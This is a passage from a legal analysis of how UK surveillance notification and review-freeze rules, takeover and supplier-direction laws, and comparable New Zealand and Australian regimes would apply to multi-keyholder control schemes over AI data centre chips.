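The freeze also applies to national security notices, but its effect on variant A is uncertain there. Suppose the Home Secretary orders an operator to make its cluster available to an intelligence agency, and the operator refers the notice for review. Switching on variant A might then reduce the operator's capability to help with the notice. Section 257(3B) covers help with any notice under the Act, so read literally, it would stop the operator from switching on variant A. The policy paper refers only to existing lawful access, which suggests that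 officials were thinking of data, but a court would start with the words of the Act.

During the review, the Technical Advisory Board considers the notice's technical requirements and financial consequences, and a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the operator and the Home Secretary give evidence. The Commissioner can set a deadline for evidence, and neither the Board nor the Commissioner has to consider anything submitted after it.

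The 2025 Regulations set two time limits. The whole review must finish within 180 days, beginning with the day of the referral. Within that period, the Home Secretary has 30 days to decide, beginning with the day the later of the two reports arrives.

The 180-day period can be extended only if the Home Secretary, a Judicial Commissioner and the operator all agree. They can agree to an extension of any length and can extend the period more than once. The Home Secretary alone can extend the 30-day period in exceptional circumstances, such as a terrorist attack or the appointment of a new Home Secretary, but not beyond the end of the review period.

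These limits answer one of Privacy International's objections, that the government could keep a company under review indefinitely. The group also feared that the freeze might apply before a company had formally received a notice, but under the final wording it does not.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve any decision by the Home Secretary to confirm or vary the notice, but section 258 sets no deadline for the approval. Under the guidance, the operator need not comply with the referred part of the notice until the Commissioner has approved the decision. However, section 257 ties the freeze to the Home Secretary's review, so one could argue that the freeze ends when the Home Secretary decides, even if the Commissioner has not yet approved it. A careful Home Secretary would get the approval before announcing the decision.

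The law is also unclear about what happens if the 180 days run out without a decision. The freeze lasts until the Home Secretary has reviewed the notice "in accordance with" a subsection that requires a review within the time limit. On one reading, the freeze would continue until the Home Secretary finished the review, however late. The government would then benefit from missing its deadline, so an operator would have good grounds to ask a court to intervene.

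### Variant C on two timelines

Suppose the operator has been given a notification notice but no technical capability notice, and serves more than 10,000 persons. On 1 March 2027 it reports that it will switch on variant C on 1 September. Suppose also that six months is a reasonable time. The Home Secretary decides to give a technical capability notice requiring the operator to remain able to decrypt customers' data. The table compares a notice given two months before the planned switch-on with one given a month after it. The invented dates are those on which the Home Secretary gives the notice, the operator refers it and the reports arrive. The other dates follow from the rules.

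| Event | Notice before switch-on | Notice after switch-on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports variant C | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Last day for the Home Secretary to ask for more information under the guidance | 15 March 2027 | 15 March 2027 |
| Home Secretary gives the notice | 1 July 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Operator refers the whole notice and the freeze begins | 15 July 2027 | 15 October 2027 |
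| Later of the two reports arrives | 1 December 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 30-day decision period ends | 30 December 2027 | 30 March 2028 |
| 180-day review period ends | 10 January 2028 | 11 April 2028 |
| Result on 1 September 2027 | The operator must leave variant C off | The operator can switch variant C on |

The report on 1 March does not start a standstill in either case, because section 258A has no ban like the one in section 257(3A). If the Home Office is still consulting on 1 September, the operator can go ahead.

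In practice, a company may feel unable to proceed with a security change after notifying the government. The Open Rights Group believes that some companies have already held back changes while negotiating with the Home Office, because they expected a technical capability notice if they proceeded without agreement. Secrecy rules make this hard to check, but such pressure is plausible, since a company may prefer not to build something it expects to have to undo.

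On the first timeline, if the operator declined to refer the notice, there would be no freeze, but it would still have to comply with the notice. If it refers the notice and wins, it can switch on variant C about four months late. If it loses, it must remain able to decrypt the data, and variant C cannot launch as designed.

Between 1 and 15 July, the operator has the notice but has not yet referred it, so the freeze has not begun. The operator might use this gap to switch on variant C and refer the notice afterwards. That would breach the duty to maintain decryption if the duty applies immediately. But if the notice gives the operator six months to take all the required steps, the operator could argue that it has nothing to comply with yet. The Home Secretary can close this gap by making the duty to keep existing access immediate and allowing time only for new systems.

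On the second timeline, variant C is already running when the review begins, and the operator can leave it on. The freeze blocks only changes that would further harm lawful access. For example, the operator could not raise the number of approvals from three to four or extend the scheme to its logs. If it had moved only half its customers to variant C by 15 October, it could not move the rest. An operator that expects a notice therefore has a reason to move all its customers at once, although a gradual launch is usually safer.

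Which party wants a quick decision also depends on whether the operator has already launched. An operator waiting to launch wants one and can refuse to extend the 180 days. An operator that has already launched gains from delay, so the Home Secretary is more likely to refuse an extension. If the Home Secretary eventually confirms the notice and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves, the operator will have to restore its access to the data as far as is reasonably practicable, which by then may require three keyholders to agree.

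## Laws under which a notified change must wait for approval

An operator that has reported a change under section 258A can go ahead while officials are still considering it. Consent laws instead require a company to tell the government about its plan and wait for permission. Intermediate laws let a company proceed after reporting its plan unless a minister orders it not to.

Section 258A does not belong in the middle group, the direction laws, which let a minister act on the same risk that the company had to report. The Home Secretary can respond to a section 258A report with a technical capability notice, but that notice has separate conditions, which the reported change may not meet.

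The UK already has a law requiring government consent for some company takeovers, and Parliament is close to passing one that would let the government issue directions to businesses, including data centre operators. New Zealand and Australia have for years required phone companies to report planned network changes.

### Takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, covers acquisitions rather than engineering. Anyone who plans to take control of a company doing certain kinds of work in the UK, whatever their nationality, must first notify the government and get its approval.

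The original regulations listed 17 sectors, including artificial intelligence, computing hardware, communications and data infrastructure. In 2025 the government consulted on redefining several of them. The definitions are narrower than the sector names. For example, the original AI definition covered companies developing AI for identifying people or objects, for advanced robotics or for cyber security, so a company that only rented out chips could fall outside it.

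A buyer takes control of a company when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50% or reaches 75%, or when it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs.

Once the government has accepted a notification, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment can take another 30 working days, plus 45 more if the case is difficult. Unless the buyer agrees to a further extension, the limit is 105 working days, or about five months, not counting time during the assessment when the government is waiting for information it has formally demanded.

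Under section 13, an acquisition that needed approval and went ahead without it is void, so the buyer does not legally control the shares it paid for. The buyer may also have committed a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and a company can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The government can validate the deal afterwards if it turns out to be harmless.

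These rules would not normally affect a keyholder, because a keyholder buys no shares. But a scheme's designers could bring a keyholder within the Act by accident. For example, they might give one keyholder a special share with a veto over changes to the company's constitution, to prevent the data centre's owners from later voting to scrap key control. If the company is in a listed sector, the veto may well count as the power to block a class of resolution, and the keyholder would have to notify the government and wait for approval.

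### Could a foreign keyholder gain control of the chips?

The Act also lets a minister call in an acquisition of assets if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. Nobody has to notify these acquisitions in advance, so this part of the Act is not a consent law.

Assets include land, movable objects, and ideas or information with economic value. AI chips are movable objects, and a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are information. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring "a right or interest in, or in relation to" it that lets them use it, or direct or control its use, or do either to a greater extent than before.

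The government can block a deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 even if ownership does not change. It first used the Act to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The university would have kept ownership of the technology.

A keyholder does not want to use the chips itself, so the question is whether it can "direct or control" how someone else uses them. That depends on how much one keyholder can do without the others.

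Under the example scheme, a single foreign keyholder probably does not gain control. It cannot authorise a large job without two others, and it cannot block one if three others approve. The government could argue that the keyholder had no say before and now has some, so it has control "to a greater extent". That stretches the words, because a person who cannot determine the outcome does not obviously direct anything.

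The answer changes if one body's approval is essential. If the chips needed an unlocking signal from a foreign manufacturer before each large job, the manufacturer would decide which large jobs ran. A court would probably reject any argument by the manufacturer that a veto only prevents uses and does not choose them, because whoever approves or refuses each job controls how the chips are used in a fairly ordinary sense.

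Three foreign keyholders could also decide every case if they voted together. The Act can combine the rights of connected people, and of people who coordinate for a common purpose, so the government could treat three keyholders under the influence of one foreign state as a single holder. Five organisations that each reach their own decision are not coordinating how the chips are used, even if they apply the same published safety rules and so, in a sense, share a purpose. It would be odd for the law to disregard their independence, which is the reason for having several keyholders.

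A keyholder that held part of a key without a contract entitling it to refuse approval would have practical power over the chips, but arguably no "right" in relation to them. Keyholders would almost always have a contract, though, if only because they would want to be paid or protected from lawsuits.

If the government did call in the arrangement, it could make an interim order to stop the parties from carrying it out during the assessment. A final order could then block the arrangement or attach conditions, such as a requirement that at least three keyholders be British. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate to the risk.

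Finishing the installation quickly would not prevent a review, because the government can generally call in an asset acquisition up to five years after it happens, provided it acts within six months of learning of it. A scheme's designers could avoid this long uncertainty by notifying voluntarily, which starts the same 30-working-day review as a compulsory notification.

The Act could stop a particular keyholder from taking part, but it gives the government no general power over key control. If separate departments of the operator held all the keys, there would be no acquisition to block.

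### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

A Bill now before Parliament would give ministers a power that fits key control much better. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The Bill is not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the wording described here.

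Most of the Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations), which set cyber security duties for essential services. The Bill would add data centres to those services. A minister told a Commons committee that the rules would cover medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and very large ones that serve only their owner (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). The government proposed that Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervise them.

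Whether a data centre qualifies depends on how much power its computing equipment is rated to use. As introduced, the Bill set the thresholds at 1 megawatt for a data centre serving others and 10 megawatts for one serving its owner. Training a large AI model takes far more than a megawatt, so the example scheme's data centre would almost certainly qualify. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed letting Ofcom include smaller sites whose failure would do serious damage.

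Data centres would have to report significant incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. This duty covers things that have gone wrong rather than changes an operator is planning, so it is no substitute for section 258A.

Part 4 of the Bill is more relevant because it lets ministers give directions on national security grounds. Clause 43, the original power, lets a minister direct a regulated company if a compromise of its systems creates a risk to national security. Key control is meant to make such a compromise harder, so the clause is an awkward basis for banning it. The government would need to show that the scheme had left the cluster open to attack or sabotage.

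On 24 August 2026 the government laid 64 amendments to add a second power, over suppliers. The new power is based on those that ministers used to restrict equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in British 5G networks, according to The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*.

### Directions about a supplier of key control

The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains the text of the supplier power. A minister could direct a company that uses, or might use, another person's "goods, services or facilities" in connection with its systems, if that use could create a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. It could forbid the company from installing something, or require it to remove, disable or modify what it had already installed.

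This could apply to all three variants of the example scheme, including variant A, which a technical capability notice probably can't cover. An outside keyholder that examines requests and sends approvals is providing a service, and a manufacturer that supplies the locking hardware is providing goods. If either the service or the hardware created a national security risk, a minister could order the operator to stop using it.

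The locations of the supplier and the service would not matter, because ministers would give the direction to the data centre. They would not need to enforce anything against a keyholder in another country.

The power still depends on a risk from the supplier's involvement. A minister who disliked outsiders restraining a British data centre would have to explain why that endangered national security. This might be easy if three keyholders were companies subject to a hostile state. It would be much harder if they were a British university, a charity and an accountancy firm, though the government could still argue that any outside veto was dangerous if the armed forces needed the cluster.

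Regulations would also have to specify the companies that can receive directions. The government could name companies that the NIS Regulations cover, companies whose activities are essential to the economy or daily life, and companies that provide essential goods or services. Parliament would normally approve the regulations first. In an urgent case, ministers could make them at once, but they would lapse after 28 days (not counting long parliamentary breaks) unless both Houses approved them. Anything done under them before they lapsed would remain valid.

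### Whether referral would mean waiting

A data centre would not at first have to tell the government about its suppliers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) told a Lords committee in a memorandum that it would begin with voluntary referrals. A company thinking of using a risky product could refer it to the government, which would investigate and decide whether to give a direction. The department considered this sufficient based on current intelligence.

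Ministers could later make referral compulsory through regulations, if they thought this necessary or expedient for national security. The regulations would define which transactions a company had to refer, perhaps by value, supplier, or how critical the transaction was to an essential service. They could easily cover a contract with five keyholders.

It is unclear whether a company would have to wait for approval after a compulsory referral. The clause requires the company only to refer the transaction so that a minister can decide whether to give a direction. It does not ban completing the transaction in the meantime, and its list of what the regulations can cover does not mention such a ban. However, the department's memorandum says the scheme would refer purchases to the government "for clearance", which suggests that the company would need consent.

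Ministers would probably argue that a power to create and enforce a referral scheme includes a power to make companies wait. A company would reply that Parliament says so expressly when it wants to suspend business deals, as in the 2021 Act. The company has the better argument on the wording, but the government could remove the doubt by adding a line to the Bill.

The time limits for a decision are also undecided. Separate regulations would set them and define when they pause, for instance when a company misses a deadline for supplying information. The department wrote that it would not use the supplier power until the limits were in place.

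### Secrecy and appeals under the Bill

Secrecy is automatic under section 258A, but under the supplier power a minister would have to impose it, and could do so only if it was necessary and proportionate for national security. If the minister did not impose it, the operator could tell its keyholders everything.

The minister would normally have to consult both the data centre and the supplier, publish a notice of each direction with a summary of the reasons, and report each year on the number of directions given. But the minister could leave out of the notice anything that would harm national security or might unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests, and could skip the consultation for national security reasons. A keyholder might therefore lose its role without being consulted or told why, if the minister also forbade the data centre to explain. The Record noted that, unlike in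 the 5G regime, ministers would not first have to designate the supplier publicly.

MPs argued early on about Parliament's access to directions. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked in committee whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister replied "Yes". Spencer raised that answer again in a point of order at a later sitting, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

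A company could challenge a direction by judicial review. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment allowing a fuller appeal to the Upper Tribunal against penalties and formal findings that a company had broken a direction. The direction itself would still have been open to challenge only by judicial review.

Clement-Jones and Kidron also proposed a clause, in the House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to let ministers shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. Regulations under the clause could have required operators to install any equipment needed for a shutdown. Key control is compatible with this power in principle, since stopping a job and approving one are different functions. But under variant B the operator needs three approvals to alter the cluster's software, so it would have to install the emergency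 switch before the keyholders' control began, or get the keyholders' agreement.

### New Zealand and Spark's 5G network

New Zealand's Telecommunications (Interception Capability and Security) Act 2013 falls between a direction law and a consent law. It requires network operators to report certain plans to the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

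The duty applies to the sensitive parts of a network listed in section 47, including the centres from which an operator runs the network, its interception equipment, and places where large volumes of customer data collect. Under section 48, an operator must report a planned purchase for one of these areas before it approaches the market, and a planned change while it is still developing the proposal. This is much earlier than section 258A requires, since a British operator can sign contracts before giving notice.

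An operator can carry out a plan it has reported unless the GCSB's Director-General considers that the plan would raise more than a minimal security risk and tells the operator so. In that case, the operator must not carry out the plan and has to propose a way to prevent or reduce the risk. If the Director-General accepts the proposal, the operator can go ahead on those terms. If they can't agree and the risk is significant, the Director-General can refer the case to the responsible minister, who can give a binding direction. An independent commissioner reviews the Director-General's assessment before the minister decides.

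Spark, one of the country's largest phone companies, went through this procedure in 2018. It had told the GCSB that it planned to use Huawei equipment in the radio part of its 5G network. On 28 November it announced that the Director-General had found the plan would raise significant national security risks. The Act therefore barred Spark from carrying it out.

The government stressed, correctly as a matter of law, that this was not a ban on Huawei and that Spark could still propose ways to reduce the risk. But Spark wanted to launch 5G within about two years, and it would have been hard to order equipment during a long negotiation with an uncertain result. Spark launched its first 5G services in 2019 with equipment from Nokia. There is no public sign that the minister ever gave a direction, so the Director-General's warning seems to have been enough to stop the plan.

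Spark also announced publicly that it had notified the GCSB, what the GCSB had concluded and why Spark could not proceed. A British operator with a notification notice could not make such an announcement.

New Zealand's law may not apply to key control, however. The Act covers operators of public telecommunications networks and those who supply others with the means to provide telecommunications services, and a company renting out AI chips may be neither. Its security rules also aim to keep outsiders from spying on or disrupting a network. Key control run by trusted local bodies might reduce that risk, in which case the GCSB would have no ground to object.

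### Australia's duty on carriers

From September 2018, section 314A of Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 required carriers, the companies that own the main networks, to notify the government of planned changes to their services or systems. In 2025 the government moved these security duties into the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Carriers must give notice of a change if it is likely to have a "material adverse effect" on their capacity to meet their duty to protect their networks.

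This resembles the British test, with two differences. The word "adverse" excludes improvements, whereas "material effect" in the UK's 2025 Regulations includes them. The duty protects the network against interference and unauthorised access, whereas section 258A protects the state's own access. A carrier that added strong encryption might make its network safer and so have nothing to report under this duty. A separate Australian duty, in section 202B of the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979, is closer to section 258A because it covers changes likely to harm a carrier's capacity to help with interception.

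Under the original security scheme, an official had 30 days to raise a concern, ask for more information or confirm that there was no problem. Section 314A did not expressly forbid the carrier to proceed during that time. A sensible carrier would still wait, because the government could later order it to undo the work at its own expense.

The power to give such orders has stricter conditions than the British supplier power would have. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency, must first produce an adverse security assessment, and the government must have tried to reach agreement with the company. The company can ask a tribunal to reconsider the merits of ASIO's assessment, a broader challenge than judicial review allows.

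Australia excluded Huawei from 5G without relying on a published order of this kind. In August 2018, shortly before the notification duty began, ministers told carriers that they might be unable to protect their networks if they used suppliers likely to be subject to a foreign government's orders. Carriers understood that this covered Huawei, and the prospect of a direction was enough to make them exclude it.

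### How the laws compare with section 258A

The table lists compulsory notification and the call-in of assets under the 2021 Act separately because only compulsory notification automatically makes anyone wait. It describes the supplier power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as the government tabled it.

| Law | Trigger | Waiting period | Who decides | Secrecy | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
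| Section 258A | Change with a material effect on the capability to help, if the operator holds a notice | Reasonable notice, but no need for consent | Nobody, unless the Home Secretary uses another power | Automatic | Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| 2021 Act, companies in listed sectors | Gaining control through shares or votes | 30 working days, and up to 75 more after a call-in, with extensions by agreement | Secretary of State | Government publishes final orders, with redactions | Judicial review |
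| 2021 Act, assets | Gaining use or control of an asset, with no duty to notify | None without an interim order | Secretary of State | Government publishes final orders, with redactions | Judicial review |
| UK Bill, supplier power | National security risk from a supplier, with voluntary referral at first | None stated | Secretary of State | Only if the minister imposes it | Judicial review |
| New Zealand | Planned purchase or change in a sensitive part of a network | Operator must stop once warned of a more than minimal risk | GCSB Director-General, then the minister | Spark could publish the outcome | Commissioner's review before a direction, and the courts |
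| Australia, security duty | Change likely to harm the carrier's ability to protect its network | 30 days for a reply in the original scheme, with no express ban on proceeding | Minister, after an ASIO assessment | Duty is public, but some security information is protected | Tribunal review of ASIO's assessment, and the courts |

The duty to report comes from a secret notice to a particular company only under section 258A. The other reporting duties are in public legislation, so a keyholder can read them and work out roughly what the data centre must report. But a direction under the Bill's supplier power could be as secret as a notification notice if the minister forbade the data centre to disclose it.

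Section 258A also has the vaguest trigger of the laws that require notice. Lawyers can usually tell whether a buyer has crossed the 25% threshold, and operators in New Zealand can at least start from a list of sensitive areas. A "material effect" on the capability to help is much harder to identify. This vagueness is tolerable in a law that only requires a report, because an operator in doubt can send one and carry on. If the same test decided whether engineers had to stop work for five months, operators would either halt many harmless updates or interpret the test narrowly.

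Parliament also could not simply copy the 2021 Act's sanction, which makes an unapproved deal void. A court can treat a share transfer as though it never happened, but declaring a software installation void would not restore a decryption key the operator had already destroyed. A consent law for key control would have to stop the operator before it makes the change, as New Zealand's law does, or set penalties large enough to deter it.

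## Whether advance notice would let the state stop a key scheme before deployment

Advance notice could help the government stop an existing data centre from switching on variant C, in which the operator needs three keyholders to decrypt its customers' data. It would help much less against variant A, which only limits very large jobs. The notification notice gives the government only information and time, so the government would need a different power to stop either variant.

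While the 2024 Act was going through Parliament, critics called this combination a veto and ministers denied this. Both sides were partly right, because they were mostly talking about different parts of the law.

### The argument in six steps

The case for thinking that section 258A endangers key control runs as follows:

1. The Home Secretary can give the data centre's operator a notification notice.
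2. Installing key control is a relevant change, so the operator has to report it.
3. The report arrives early enough for the government to act on it.
4. Some other power reaches the scheme.
5. The government can use that power before the launch.
6. Secrecy keeps the keyholders from resisting.

The argument depends on every step except the one about secrecy. The government could defeat the keyholders even if they knew everything, so secrecy only makes its job easier.

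Advance notice also matters less if the Home Office would hear about the scheme anyway. It probably would, because the operator may well want publicity. Customers, rival laboratories and foreign governments can trust a limit on large jobs only if they know that it exists and roughly how it works. If the operator announced its plans a year ahead, the Home Secretary could start consulting on a technical capability notice the next day, without relying on section 258A. Advance notice would be most useful against a scheme that the operator plans quietly and reveals at launch.

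### Would the Home Office hear in time?

The Home Secretary cannot give a notification notice to a new company that has never answered a warrant, so the duty does not cover a scheme run by such a company. The government could argue that a technical capability notice can go to a company that is still planning to become an operator, but it would first have to know about the scheme, and advance notice was supposed to provide that knowledge. Officials will at least know that someone is building a large data centre, because it needs planning permission and a great deal of electricity, but they will not learn from this who can unlock the chips.

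An established cloud company is easier to reach with a notice, but the notice will cover an AI cluster only if someone at the Home Office thinks of the cluster as a source of evidence and includes it. The government forecast that it would give notices to only a few companies that routinely help investigators, and it probably cares most about their email, messaging and storage. Still, the Home Secretary can close this gap by adding the cluster to the notice, which doesn't require a judge's approval.

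Whether the operator then has to report the scheme depends on the variant. Variant C plainly reduces the operator's access to data and variant B may do so, but variant A leaves that access unchanged. The government is most likely to hear about variant A if a cautious operator reports it anyway. An operator might do so because the test is vague, a missed report could lead to an injunction, and an unnecessary report takes little effort. CCIA expected companies to face this uncertainty often, and warned of an "unmanageable volume of changes". If it was right, officials could learn of variant A from a report that the operator did not have to send, but they could also overlook that report among the others.

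The operator has a better argument about timing. It could claim that "reasonable time" means time to assess a change and adapt to it, and does not include time to prepare an order against it. Ministers described the purpose of notice in much the same way. According to TheyWorkForYou, Tugendhat told the Commons committee that officials needed time to evaluate the effect on lawful access, and that investigators needed time to adjust how they work. On that view, if the police could adapt to variant C in six weeks, six weeks' notice would be enough.

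A court would probably allow somewhat longer. The Notices Code directs the Home Secretary to the older notices if intervention is necessary, so the system seems designed to allow some time to consider them. But a court should hesitate to allow enough time for the entire procedure, because the duty to report would then work as a standstill, which ministers told Parliament it was not.

### Could another power stop the launch?

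At present, advance notice would probably let the state stop variant C before deployment, because a technical capability notice can require the operator to keep the ability to remove encryption. Apple's pending claim could narrow that power, but the Home Secretary can keep giving these notices to other companies until the Tribunal decides.

The state could probably use the same power to get investigators an exception from variant B, but the power does not cover variant A. A national security notice might reserve part of the cluster for the intelligence agencies, which would weaken variant A but not prevent it.

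The government also has to act before the scheme is switched on. In its response to the consultation on the regulations, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the Home Office wrote that a technical capability notice would need a new consultation, and that an existing notification notice would not by itself speed up the process. That is formally correct, because the notification notice shortens no stage. In practice the process would still go faster, because officials would start with the operator's description of the scheme and its launch date, and the new consultation has no minimum length.

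There are no public figures on how long the Home Office takes to prepare a technical capability notice. Six months' warning would probably be enough time to prepare one for a single data centre, but six weeks would be a rush. The consultation also alerts the operator, which can bring the launch forward if it has already given reasonable notice of the change. To be sure of stopping variant C, the government would need most of its case ready before it started consulting.

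If the notice does arrive first, the review freeze keeps variant C off while the operator challenges it.

### What the keyholders could do about it

The government's order is secret but the scheme is not, so five keyholders who expected to start work on 1 September will notice if they don't. They can ask why, complain in public, and refuse to endorse a weaker version.

Keyholders would still lack the facts they needed to resist effectively. techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2024), its evidence to the Commons committee, pointed out that a foreign company could not disclose a notice even "to a court or regulatory authority in its home jurisdiction". American objections seem to have mattered in Apple's case, but a Canadian keyholder could hardly ask its government to object to an order that neither knew about. Nor do keyholders have a right to give evidence if the operator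 refers a technical capability notice for review. The reviewers must hear from the operator and the Home Secretary, but they don't have to hear from anyone else.

The operator would therefore have to defend the scheme, and it may not care much about it. Apple was defending a product it sold to its customers, whereas key control slows an operator's work and mostly benefits other people. An operator that had accepted key control reluctantly, perhaps to satisfy an investor, might welcome a notice as a reason to drop the scheme.

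Keyholders could reduce this risk by negotiating a contract in which the operator promises not to run very large jobs until the scheme is working. The operator would then lose money every week the scheme was delayed, which would give it a reason to fight the delay. The keyholders can rely on that promise without learning why the launch is late.

### What each side said about a veto

Apple (2023) made one of the earliest detailed objections, in its response to the consultation that preceded the Bill. It called the duty to report a "pre-clearance requirement" and argued that the Home Office could use it to block new security technology. "Pre-clearance" was the wrong word, because a company that has given proper notice can go ahead. Elsewhere in the submission, Apple wrote more carefully that the UK wanted to prohibit the release of a security feature "unless the UK receives advance notice",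 which is a fair description of section 258A.

Apple had a stronger argument about the review freeze. It correctly pointed out that a company would have to hold back a product even if the Technical Advisory Board later found the notice unworkable, or a Judicial Commissioner found it disproportionate. The delay would harm a company whose objections were upheld. But Apple was wrong to call the freeze an "extra-judicial injunction", because a Judicial Commissioner has to approve the notice before the company receives it.

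The Lords first debated the Bill on 20 November 2023. Hansard's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023) records the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Fox saying that the amendments could let the Home Secretary intervene in companies' operational decisions and "in some cases block" them. In Hansard's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2023), Lord Sharpe replied for the government that such concerns were "misplaced" and that the Bill contained neither a veto nor a pre-clearance requirement. But he had explained in his opening speech that a company could not reduce lawful access while a notice was under review. The statements are consistent, but for a company that had a finished product and had just received a notice, this restriction would have much the same effect as a veto.

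The language grew stronger in January 2024, when Apple warned that the UK could "attempt to secretly veto new user protections globally" (Silicon UK, *Apple Warns UK Against Instituting ‘Secret Veto’ On Security Tech*). MacRumors' *Apple Warns Proposed UK Law Could 'Secretly Veto' Global User Protections* (2024) said the Home Office might be able to decline security updates without telling the public, but the duty to report gave the Home Office no such power.

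techUK made the more precise claim that month. techUK argued that advance notice and the freeze, used together, could amount to a "de facto power to indefinitely veto" changes to products. ITIF's *The IPA Amendments Bill Questions the UK’s Ambition to Be a Leader* (2024), from an American technology think tank, accepted that the duty to report did not let the government block anything, and relied on techUK for the combined effect. In its March evidence techUK accepted the same point, and set out the sequence it feared: a company reports a change, the Home Secretary begins work on a technical capability notice, and the approved notice stops the change.

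Some campaigners separated the powers less carefully. The duty to report does not itself let the UK prevent secure services from launching, though Open Rights Group's *ORG’s Submission to the House of Commons Public Bill Committee* claimed it would. Privacy International's *PI's Response to the UK Government's Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* objected more generally to the Bill's effect on companies that wanted to introduce privacy and security measures.

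When the Bill reached the Commons, the Scottish National Party MP Stuart McDonald warned that the powers could "significantly delay, or de facto veto, updates to security". According to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [Lords] Debate* (2024), Tugendhat called this "simply incorrect", because the notice "merely enables a conversation". But at the end of the debate he said the changes to the notices regime asked companies to maintain the status quo until they had discussed it with the government, which is close to what critics feared. Section 258A does not require companies to wait. The freeze does, but only once a company has received and challenged a different notice.

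McDonald tried again in committee on 7 March, after Tugendhat said that the notification process gave the Home Secretary "no ability" to delay, prevent or alter a launch. McDonald replied that the objection was to the notices in combination. Tugendhat answered that many of the powers had existed for a long time and that the government had not come across the problem. This was a weak answer because the freeze was new, so earlier experience could not have shown how it would work together with a duty to give warning. Two weeks later, techUK's *Joint Statement* (2024) complained that Home Office briefings had covered only the amendments, not the operation of the regime as a whole.

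Paragraph 14.2 of the Notices Code now repeats the ministers' position that a notification notice gives no power to intervene and that the operator does not need consent. This is correct if section 258A is read alone.

The critics are also right in substance about the combined powers, but the word "indefinitely" is out of date. techUK worried that the Home Secretary could extend a review alone, and asked for a 180-day limit in the Act. The regulations eventually set that limit, and the Home Secretary cannot extend it alone. Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Regulations* (2025) criticises the 180-day limit for still leaving companies in a "purgatory environment". Six months is a long delay in the AI industry, but it does not give the state the power to reject a change.

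If the Home Secretary confirms a technical capability notice at the end of the process, the company cannot launch the product as designed, so the notice is in effect a veto. A judge must approve it both at the start and at the end. Advance notice from the company only improves the government's chance of acting before the launch. It matters a good deal for variant C and hardly at all for variant A, because its value depends on whether the government has a notice it can lawfully use.

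### Pressure in private talks

Officials can ask an operator to change or drop a scheme without a judge's approval. Once they receive a report, they know whom to ask and when.

Ministers present these talks as cooperation. Sharpe told the Lords that advance notice would leave time to discuss "possible mitigations" with the company. The talks will often be only that, and an operator may be glad to learn of a problem before it buys the hardware. But both sides know that the Home Secretary has powers to use if the talks fail. Jarvis told a Commons committee in June 2025 (Hansard) that the government preferred to work closely with technology companies, but needed powers "for when collaboration is not sufficient".

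This kind of pressure may matter more for variant A than for variant C, because the government has no clear legal means of stopping variant A, and an operator that understood the law could refuse. But an operator that hopes to sell computing to the government, or needs help with a power connection, has reasons to agree that are unrelated to surveillance law. It may also overestimate the government's powers, especially if it has not shown the notice to an outside lawyer.

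The Home Secretary cannot lawfully give a notice to punish a company for being unhelpful. But if an official hinted at one in a private meeting, outsiders would not know, and a company that gave in would have no notice to challenge in court.

### Has advance notice held back security work?

The Home Office responded to fears about innovation by arguing in its consultation response that the notices regime has operated for decades "without a demonstrable impact on innovation". Sharpe traced the regime back to the 1980s.

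The lack of demonstrable harm from the early notices is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outsiders can't see a product that a company decided not to build. They would see no demonstrable harm even if there had been some. The early notices also date from when the industry consisted of telephone networks, which had little in common with companies that update their software every few weeks. techUK made a similar point when it told the Commons committee that the powers came from a vastly different technological era.

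The Home Office updated the response containing this claim on 24 March 2025, about a month after Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection from new British users. In its 2023 submission, Apple had warned that the existing law could force a company like itself "to publicly withdraw critical security features from the UK market". Apple did not explain the withdrawal, but the reported technical capability notice is the most likely reason. If so, the regime had at least left British users somewhat less secure, though that is not the same as holding back innovation. Apple controlled whether its prediction came true, and the feature had already launched, so the episode provides little evidence about a duty to report products before launch.

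The critics' evidence is not much better, because nearly all of it is predictions by companies that would have to comply. Apple argued that the duty would discourage investment in security technology. CCIA expected it to be a "drag on innovation" and thought that the most affected services might leave the UK. In committee, McDonald read from a letter by academics and other experts who feared that bureaucracy would slow security updates. The final rules partly address that concern by exempting software fixes, but they do not exempt new encryption.

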